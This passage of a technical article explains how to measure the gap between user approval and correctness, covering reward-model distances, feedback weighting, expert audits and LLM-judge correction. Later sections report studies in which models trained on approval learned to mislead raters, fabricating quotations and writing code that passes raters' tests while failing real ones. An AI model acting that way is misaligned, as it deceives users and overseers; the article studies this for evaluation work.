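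$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some fixed number $U$. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC gives no such lower limit, and can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies identically.

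This guarantee covers every switch that raises the proxy's score, not only the switch to its top-scoring response. Proxy B has a STARC distance above zero because it scores the response worth 1 above the response worth 4. That error matters only if the system will ever have to choose between poor options.

In 49,152 pairs of rewards from small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with the comparable version of STARC. Estimates were rougher in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling noise put two equivalent rewards at a distance of 0.90 instead of 0, but the estimates still put the four rewards they compared with the true one in the right order. For a chatbot whose reward depends only on the prompt and a single reply, the usual version of STARC is twice the EPIC distance if both use the same weights,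 so the choice between them matters mainly for systems that act over several steps.

Both measures need a reference reward to compare with, and Gleave and colleagues concede that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest paying once for a good substitute. If the substitute is within 0.1 of the truth and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the truth.

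### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, which is a form of pairwise agreement. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. The labels come from programs, people and language models, and reflect correctness more than popularity.

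RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other tests, and the models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship on code and maths problems.

Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict from benchmark scores. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed for this reason.

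Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also calculated the regret of choosing the most accurate reward model as a percentage of the best gain available. If the best reward model would raise true reward by 10 points and the most accurate one raises it by 7, the regret is 30%. They used another reward model as the ground truth, so these figures share the weakness of any simulated reference. The results were similar with a different substitute for the ground truth and with a GPT model as the judge.

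Their explanation is that an error's effect depends on the policy. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out producing the mediocre response far more often than the best one. Training on the true reward makes the mediocre response even more common, and progress can stall for a long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 has lower accuracy but gets the policy to the best response sooner. Other errors hardly matter, because they concern responses that the policy almost never produces or that score below its current average. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize errors on below-average responses. It usually predicted the gain from training better, but its correlation with that gain also stayed under 0.4.

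*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each model, and the reward rose steadily both times. One of the resulting policies improved, but the other's performance on independent tests collapsed. On one benchmark, the reward model used to train the policy that collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other model.

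Across all the training runs by Lai and colleagues, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A score that counts a correct choice only if the reward model's reasons are also sound correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. That is promising, but the paper reports results for only seven reward models, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on this score. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether a model's reasons matched them. With seven data points, an observed correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the runs do little to establish that accuracy is a poor predictor.

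These studies probably disagree partly because their reward models covered different ranges of accuracy. The 113 models in the best-of-N test included many weak ones, whereas those in *R-Align* all scored between 73% and 76% on one of the benchmarks, too narrow a range for accuracy to distinguish them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among top models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores track quality overall, but that a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better chatbot after training. Training against one reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise reward scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. Benchmark accuracy is therefore good enough for discarding weak reward models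 but a poor way to choose among strong ones.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

Someone deciding whether votes can replace expert grading needs the false positive rate and the share of correct answers that raters reject, since the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. A developer deciding whether to release an update should look at the gains in approval and correctness, along with the false positive rate for each version.

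Pairwise agreement and correlation suit decisions that depend on a whole ranking, such as the order of models on a leaderboard, where mistakes near the bottom also count. They are a poor guide for a product that shows users only the top-ranked response. Regret is the better choice there, measured with the number of candidates the product will use.

A trial run with the intended policy and prompts, scored by the reference objective, gives the most direct evidence for choosing a reward model to train against. Benchmarks can narrow the candidates first. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than use the finished reward model as it is.

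Trial runs are expensive and, as Gleave and colleagues point out, can mislead. A run can fail because of the training algorithm even when the reward is fine, or succeed even when the reward is faulty. Suppose users prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks C above B. The policy will choose A and look perfect until A is unavailable and it picks C over B. EPIC or STARC could reveal the mistake beforehand if the coverage distribution includes B and C and someone has a reference reward for them.

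## Sampling deployed feedback and auditing it with experts

In the previous section's example, raters judged all 100 answers. Users of a deployed product rate very few answers, and they choose which ones. To measure the gap there, a developer has to estimate both how many answers users as a whole would approve of and how many are correct.

### Few users rate, and a thumb can mean several things

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. The developers could rate any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread across about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). Because the same clicks produce both percentages, a feedback rate is hard to interpret unless it states whether it counts turns or conversations.

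The unit also affects what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down measures. The button sits under a single reply, but someone who clicks it after the fifth reply may be rating the whole conversation. If 80% of replies are correct and errors are independent, only 33% of five-reply conversations contain no error. Comparing a rating of the conversation with the correctness of its last reply would therefore produce a gap even if every user judged perfectly. A developer can ask a sample of users who click whether they are rating the reply or the conversation.

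Sampling turns at random has the same problem. In the Google logs, conversations in which the developer sounded frustrated lasted about ten turns, and neutral ones about four. If one conversation in ten were frustrated and the rest neutral, 22% of the turns in a random sample would come from frustrated conversations.

Dissatisfied users may also be more likely to respond. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, and it labeled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. They suggest that people have to write again when a reply fails but often have no need to comment on a good one. Feedback can also skew positive, as with Meta's heart button, which recorded only approval. The imbalance therefore has to be measured separately for each product.

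### Earlier votes change later ones

On public sites, people often see a score before they vote. A high score may attract more votes in favour, but so does good content, so researchers can't separate the two effects using ordinary voting records. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated them in *Social influence bias* (2013) with a randomised experiment on a news site where users vote on one another's comments.

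Over five months, the researchers randomly gave some comments an artificial up-vote or down-vote as soon as they were posted. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 95,290 of them were left alone for comparison. According to MIT News, a comment with the artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to receive an up-vote from its next viewer. Its final rating was 25% higher on average.

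The artificial down-vote had no comparable lasting effect. It attracted more down-votes, but other users added up-votes that cancelled them out. The up-vote had an effect under some subjects (politics, business, and culture and society) but not others (economics, IT and general news).

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that an early up-vote drew a more generous group of voters. The artificial votes increased turnout, but they also changed the share of up-votes that the same groups of users gave. The effect therefore came at least partly from changed opinions, and no weighting of voters can remove that part.

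Chatbot users don't normally see one another's ratings, so the result applies mainly to forums, review sites and other sites with visible scores. If a study uses a forum's verdict as its reference objective, that reference may also depend on who voted first. A site can avoid the problem by hiding the score until a person has voted. Otherwise, people partly copy earlier votes, and a confidence interval that treats votes as independent will be too narrow.

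### Weighting feedback by response rates

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 80% are correct. Users approve of 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, but only 2% of those who approve and 6% of those who disapprove click thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Users' opinion | Answer | Number | Thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Correct | 72,000 | 1,440 up |
| Approve | Wrong | 12,000 | 240 up |
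| Disapprove | Correct | 8,000 | 480 down |
| Disapprove | Wrong | 8,000 | 480 down |

True approval is 84%, which is 4 percentage points above the share of correct answers. The developer sees 1,680 thumbs-up and 960 thumbs-down, so the *positivity rate*, thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs, is 63.6%. Using this rate as the approval rate gives a gap of about −16 points instead of +4, which makes users look much too harsh when they are slightly too lenient.

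Having experts check only the answers that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't solve this. Of those 2,640 answers, 73% are correct, so the gap would appear to be −9 points. This sample also understates the false positive rate. Users approve of 60% of all wrong answers, but only 240 of the 720 wrong answers they rated (33%) have a thumbs-up.

If the developer knows the response rates, dividing each count by its rate restores the original numbers:

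$$\frac{1{,}680}{0.02} = 84{,}000, \qquad \frac{960}{0.06} = 16{,}000.$$

Approval is then 84,000 out of 100,000, or 84%. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each click also counts for people of the same opinion who didn't click. Applied to the wrong answers alone, it gives 12,000 approvals and 8,000 disapprovals, so the false positive rate returns to 60%. That second result requires the extra assumption that people who approve of a wrong answer are as likely to click as people who approve of a correct one.

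Changes in response rates can also look like changes in quality. If a new design raised the share of approving users who click from 2% to 4%, the positivity rate would rise from 63.6% to 77.8%, even though users liked the answers no more than before.

A developer can't work out the response rates from thumbs alone. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the difficulty as "two equations in three unknowns". The developer has two counts, of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but needs the approval rate and both response rates. The counts above would be the same if users approved of only half the answers, and clicked on 3.36% of the answers they approved of and 1.92% of the rest.

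Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming plausible response rates instead, with dissatisfied users typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. In the example, that range implies approval between 72% and 91% and a gap between −8 and +11 points.

A simulation tested the approach on 10,232 chatbot replies, using GPT-4's grades in place of users' real opinions. Within each topic, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users were satisfied with 62% of replies, but only 26% of the ratings were positive. Weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because it ignored the difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic. Adding rough assumptions about that difference raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

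The assumptions helped, but the interval was too wide to detect most gaps. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the assumptions made the estimate worse. It was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average of the thumbs ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan also mention a real deployment where the quality estimated from feedback was 34% and the corrected figure was 83%, but their only source is an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

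### Measuring response rates with randomised requests

A developer can measure the response rates by choosing answers at random and asking the users who received them whether they approve. Suppose the chatbot asks for verdicts on 2,500 of the 100,000 answers, every user replies, and 2,100 approve. The estimated approval rate is then 84%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Thumbs-up appeared on 1.68% of all answers, and dividing that by 84% gives a response rate of 2% for approving users. For disapproving users, dividing the thumbs-down rate of 0.96% by 16% gives 6%.

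Weighting that week's thumbs by these rates only gives back the 84% used to calculate them, but the rates can be applied to later weeks. If the next 100,000 answers receive 1,600 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down, the weighted counts are 80,000 and 20,000, so approval has fallen to 80%. The weighted counts should also add up to the number of answers. A total of 130,000 would mean that the response rates had changed and the developer needed to ask again.

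Some users will ignore the request, and those who reply may be unrepresentative too. If 90% reply and 84% of them approve, approval among everyone asked lies between 76% and 86%, depending on what the other 10% think. If only 40% reply, the range is 34% to 94%. A one-click request about fewer answers is therefore better than a long questionnaire that most people close. The developer can also offer a random half of the users a small reward for replying. If the reward raises the reply rate and changes the approval rate, people who reply only when rewarded probably have different opinions from those who reply anyway.

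### Designing the expert audit

Weighting recovers what users think of the answers, and experts then have to establish how many are correct. The developer should sample from all answers logged in a fixed period, including those nobody rated. Experts should judge the same unit that the approval signal covers, whether single replies or whole conversations. If some users write far more than others, the developer should sample one answer per user or group answers by user when calculating the confidence interval, because answers to the same person tend to be similar.

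A plain random sample of 1,000 answers from the example would contain about 26 with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, too few to study the people who click. A *stratified* sample divides the answers into groups and draws a chosen number at random from each. The developer could take 300 answers with a thumbs-up, 300 with a thumbs-down and 400 with neither.

About 86% of the first group would be correct, 50% of the second and 80% of the third. A simple average over the 1,000 labels gives 73%, because thumbs-down answers make up a far larger share of the sample than of the log. Weighting each group by its share of all answers (1.7%, 1.0% and 97.4%) restores 80%. This design makes the overall figure less precise, since 400 labels carry nearly all the weight. The 95% margin of error is 3.8 points, compared with 2.5 for a plain random sample of 1,000. Stratifying by topic, with each topic sampled in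 proportion to its traffic, avoids that loss of precision.

The experts should work blind, without knowing whether an answer received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which version of the chatbot wrote it, or how an automatic grader scored it. The voting experiment shows how much a single visible opinion can change a judgement, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that human annotators can defer to apparent authority. Two experts should independently label part of the sample to give a first indication of errors in the reference labels.

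For a plain random sample, the number of labels needed for a margin of $h$ is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2},$$

where $p$ is the expected share of correct answers. With $p$ at 80%, a margin of 3 points takes about 680 labels, and a margin of 1 point takes about 6,100. The false positive rate needs more labels than this suggests, because only wrong answers count towards it. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of them. Even if every user gives a verdict, the margin around a false positive rate of 60% is almost 7 points.

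It is more efficient to ask users and experts about the same answers. Each answer then contributes +1 to the gap if the user approves and it is wrong, −1 if the user disapproves and it is correct, and 0 otherwise. In the example these cases make up 12%, 8% and 80% of answers, and the average is the gap of +4 points. With 1,000 answers, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.08 - 0.04^2}{1{,}000}} = 2.8 \text{ points}.$$

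Two separate samples of 1,000, one for users and one for experts, would give 3.4 points. An audit of about 1,000 shared answers has roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4-point gap from zero.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a small expert sample

An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person, can label all 100,000 answers at little cost, but its labels may be wrong in a consistent direction. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from an older method in survey sampling, measures the judge's average error on a small expert sample and subtracts it from the judge's average on everything:

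$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big).$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $y$ is the expert's. The first sum runs over the $N$ answers that only the judge has graded and the second over the $n$ answers in the audit.

Suppose the judge passes 86% of all answers. On the audited sample it passes 87%, while experts pass 81%. The judge's pass rate is therefore 6 points too high, and the estimated share of correct answers is 86 − 6 = 80%. The judge also passed one point more of the sample than of all answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest, and subtracting that point from the experts' 81% also gives 80%. The correction changes the sign of the gap between user approval and correctness. If users approve of 84% of answers, the gap is −2 points with the judge's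 raw figure and +4 with the corrected one.

The margin of error depends on how often judge and expert disagree on individual answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues give it as

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the judge's error and $\sigma^2_f$ that of its verdicts. With 500 audited answers, suppose the judge alone passes 45 and the experts alone pass 15. The margin is then 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the 500 expert labels by themselves. If the judge alone passed 65 and the experts alone 35, its average error would still be 6 points, but the margin would grow to 3.9. Using the judge would then be worse than ignoring it.

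*PPI++* (2023) removes this risk by giving the judge an adjustable weight $\lambda$. In the notation above, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - \lambda f(x_j)\big).$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, however biased the judge is. In the first version of the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 80.3% with a margin of 2.8 points.

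*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to estimate the number of expert labels needed. With a large pool of judged answers, that number falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between judge and experts, so a squared correlation of 0.5 halves it. For pass-or-fail labels, the planner can calculate the correlation from the share of correct answers, the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of correct answers it passes) and its *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it fails).

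A judge can save fewer labels than its accuracy suggests. The judge in the first version agrees with the experts on 88% of answers, but it rejects only 53% of the wrong ones. Its squared correlation with the experts is 0.33, so it saves about a third of the labels. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found that their best single judge explained 35% of the variance in preference scores, while a trained combination of ten judges explained 58%. By the same rule, combining judges would save many more labels. But the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a professor and a child, so the figures may not hold for real people.

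### When the audit and the traffic differ

Prediction-powered inference in this form assumes that the audited answers come from the same population as the rest. Developers often break this assumption by reusing an old set of expert labels. For example, suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. On an old set where half the answers are correct, it passes 60%, which is 10 points too high. On current traffic, where 80% are correct, it passes 78%. Subtracting the old 10-point error gives 68%, which is 12 points too low.

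Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction for this case. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of answers, with sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the estimated share of correct answers is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 80%. The method works even if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Those rates change if a newer chatbot makes subtler mistakes that the judge is less likely to catch.

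This correction is also less precise in some conditions, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives. Prediction-powered inference on a fresh random sample of current traffic is therefore usually the better choice, and the method of Lee and colleagues is a fallback for when only old labels exist.

Lee and colleagues also calculated when correcting a judge's estimate with expert labels works better than estimating directly from the same labels. If 80% of answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, it must be right about 89% of the time for the correction to work better. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The Arena test treated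 users' votes as the truth, so a judge would have scored lower for recognising errors that voters missed.

Some evaluations also need to combine labels on individual items into a score for a larger unit. In search, for example, people judge single documents, but the score is for the whole list of results for a query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to such scores and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. Audits have a similar mismatch when experts label single replies but users rate whole conversations.

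### Errors of LLM judges

A correction based on the average error can be wrong for particular kinds of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order among judges' systematic errors, and states that accuracy can be uneven across a test set. A judge that is 6 points too generous overall could be accurate on programming questions and 12 points too generous on medical ones, if each made up half the traffic. Comparing the gap between topics therefore requires expert labels in every topic.

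The judge's verdicts also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports tests that kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. When rejections outnumbered acceptances by the same margin, measured accuracy did not fall. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but not the judge's errors on individual answers. A developer who changes the prompt or the model behind the judge has to measure the judge's error again.

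*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) concluded that users' complaints about replies were a noisy signal for training. When a language model rewrote the replies, a reward model scored the rewrites made from scratch higher than those made using the complaints. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) argued that the evaluation was at fault.

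Researchers took 500 difficult prompts with good replies and had Gemini 3 Flash write four damaged versions of each reply, each with a different kind of error, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing essential detail. The same model then revised the 2,000 damaged replies, once with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised Gemini's fix rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

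Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The table shows how often Gemini chose the fixed one. It could also declare a tie, which counted as a mistake, so guessing would not score 50%.

| Model that revised the replies | Inserted errors | Real conversations |
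|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

One reason appears to be that judges miss the same kinds of errors as the models they grade. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed reply 87.7% of the time for errors the smaller model could correct without help, but 72.2% of the time for errors that model could correct only with feedback. Revisions made without feedback also changed the style more, which seems to have made the judge more likely to choose them.

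The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. A language model also decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and the researchers compared a sample of its decisions with human labels. Agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. Some of the "fixes" in real conversations may therefore not have fixed the problem, and the 34% could be too low. The researchers did not check the judge's choices between revisions against human choices, because the replies were too long and specialised for people to compare reliably.

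Even so, the experiment shows that disagreement between users and an LLM judge does not prove that the users are wrong. If a user reports that a program still crashes and the judge passes it, the user has information that the judge lacks. But a user can also complain about a correct answer, so the developer can't assume the user is right either.

Hiding the user's reaction from experts also hides what the user discovered, such as a crash or a missing requirement. Experts can label the answer without seeing the rest of the conversation, then label it again after reading the user's follow-up message. The user's reaction can't influence the first label, and the second can take account of what the user found. Where the two labels differ, another expert can check whether the follow-up contained new evidence or only a complaint.

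## Testing raters on answers whose correctness is known

Researchers can use a controlled experiment to test whether training on approval made a model's wrong answers harder to catch. An audit of live traffic can show only that users approve of wrong answers. In the experiment, researchers take questions with known answers and collect outputs from the model before and after it trains on approval. They then ask people to judge the outputs without telling them the correct answers or which version produced each one. If approval rises while correctness stays flat, and people accept more of the wrong outputs, the training has made the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

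### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues ran this experiment on two tasks, QuALITY and APPS. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the correct answers. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

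Both models had 7 billion parameters. One was from the Llama 2 family and the other was from DeepSeek-Coder. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning. They trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward came from people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and the general reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena.

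For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot, people had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different raters' verdicts.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 20 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. After a practice round, they dropped anyone who cheated, was careless or agreed blindly with the model, which left 35 raters for reading and 10 for programming. Raters had three minutes per reading question and could read the passage, or ten minutes per program and could run their own tests with a tool. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3,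 and any other verdict paid $1.50. In programming, a correct and fully confident verdict paid $9, and a wrong and fully confident one paid $1.

Each rater stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. The results cover 250 questions per task.

| Training run | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
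| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the runs. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The first two columns together show whether the extra approval went to wrong or correct outputs. Approving more wrong outputs raises both approval and the error rate, while approving more of the correct ones raises approval and lowers the error rate. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so if correctness stayed constant, essentially all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so raters must also have rejected more correct answers. If half the answers were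 correct both times, approval of correct answers fell by about 10 points.

Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result. The share was 71% in the reading run with the task-specific reward, 76% in the reading run with the general reward, and 90% in programming. The programming result has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both reading runs) because it depends on only ten people. Raters put at least as much effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

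### Why the false positive rate covers only some questions

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could rise simply because training had fixed the obvious mistakes.

Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers with obvious errors, of which raters accept 20%, and 50 with subtle errors, of which they accept 60%. The false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects 40 of the answers with obvious errors and changes nothing else, raters accept 32 of the remaining 60 wrong answers, or 53%. The false positive rate rises by 13 points even though the model has improved and no wrong answer has become more convincing.

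Restricting the comparison to the same questions avoids this problem but leaves fewer items. Wen and colleagues sampled 100 questions that both versions answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 on which they differed. They reweighted the results to estimate overall approval and error rates. Each false positive rate therefore comes from about 100 questions. If the judgements are independent, the margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 points, so the true increase in the programming run could be between 5 and 32 points. The restriction also excludes any mistakes that training introduced on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

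### How wrong outputs got past the raters

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes started an argument defending one option and ended it defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

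Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first. A rater accepted one program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the full tests for its problem. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the rater caught its error. The trained model also wrote code with fewer functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which resembled the ones the model had trained on.

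As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. The full effect therefore depends on rewarding something other than correctness, not just on using reinforcement learning.

### Assertive wording

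Raters can miss errors in confidently worded answers even when nobody has trained the model to sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Paid crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

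| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but about a tenth as many in assertive ones.

The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles and excluded refusals, so their percentages correspond to roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors. These are enough to show that crowdworkers missed most errors, and probably enough to separate cautious answers from assertive ones, but too few to show that crowdworkers did worse on assertive answers than on answers written without any instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Judging by their pay, the crowdworkers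 typically spent under three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error.

Raters who notice an error may still penalise it only slightly. In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark errors and another to rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it far less. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, although this doesn't show which influenced the other. Training a model on overall ratings could therefore reward assertiveness more than accuracy.

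### A failed replication of the reading result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in Wen and colleagues' training code. For the reading task, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

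The reading model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate and could raise its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. In reruns with the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported, but the model also chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run that used the general reward, but gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

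Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't check everything, but it is less convincing for the shortened stories, since a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The original paper mentioned neither limitation.

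The replication had no human raters, so it can't show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. It also doesn't cast doubt on the verdicts Wen and colleagues collected, because their raters did have the passage. The reading experiment still shows that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

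The programming result is better supported, though nobody in this exchange has repeated it. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, one of the things that made errors hard to spot.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent support for the general concern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. The experiment measured how often such language appeared but did not test whether raters could tell right answers from wrong ones.

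### Stronger models, more practice and AI assistance

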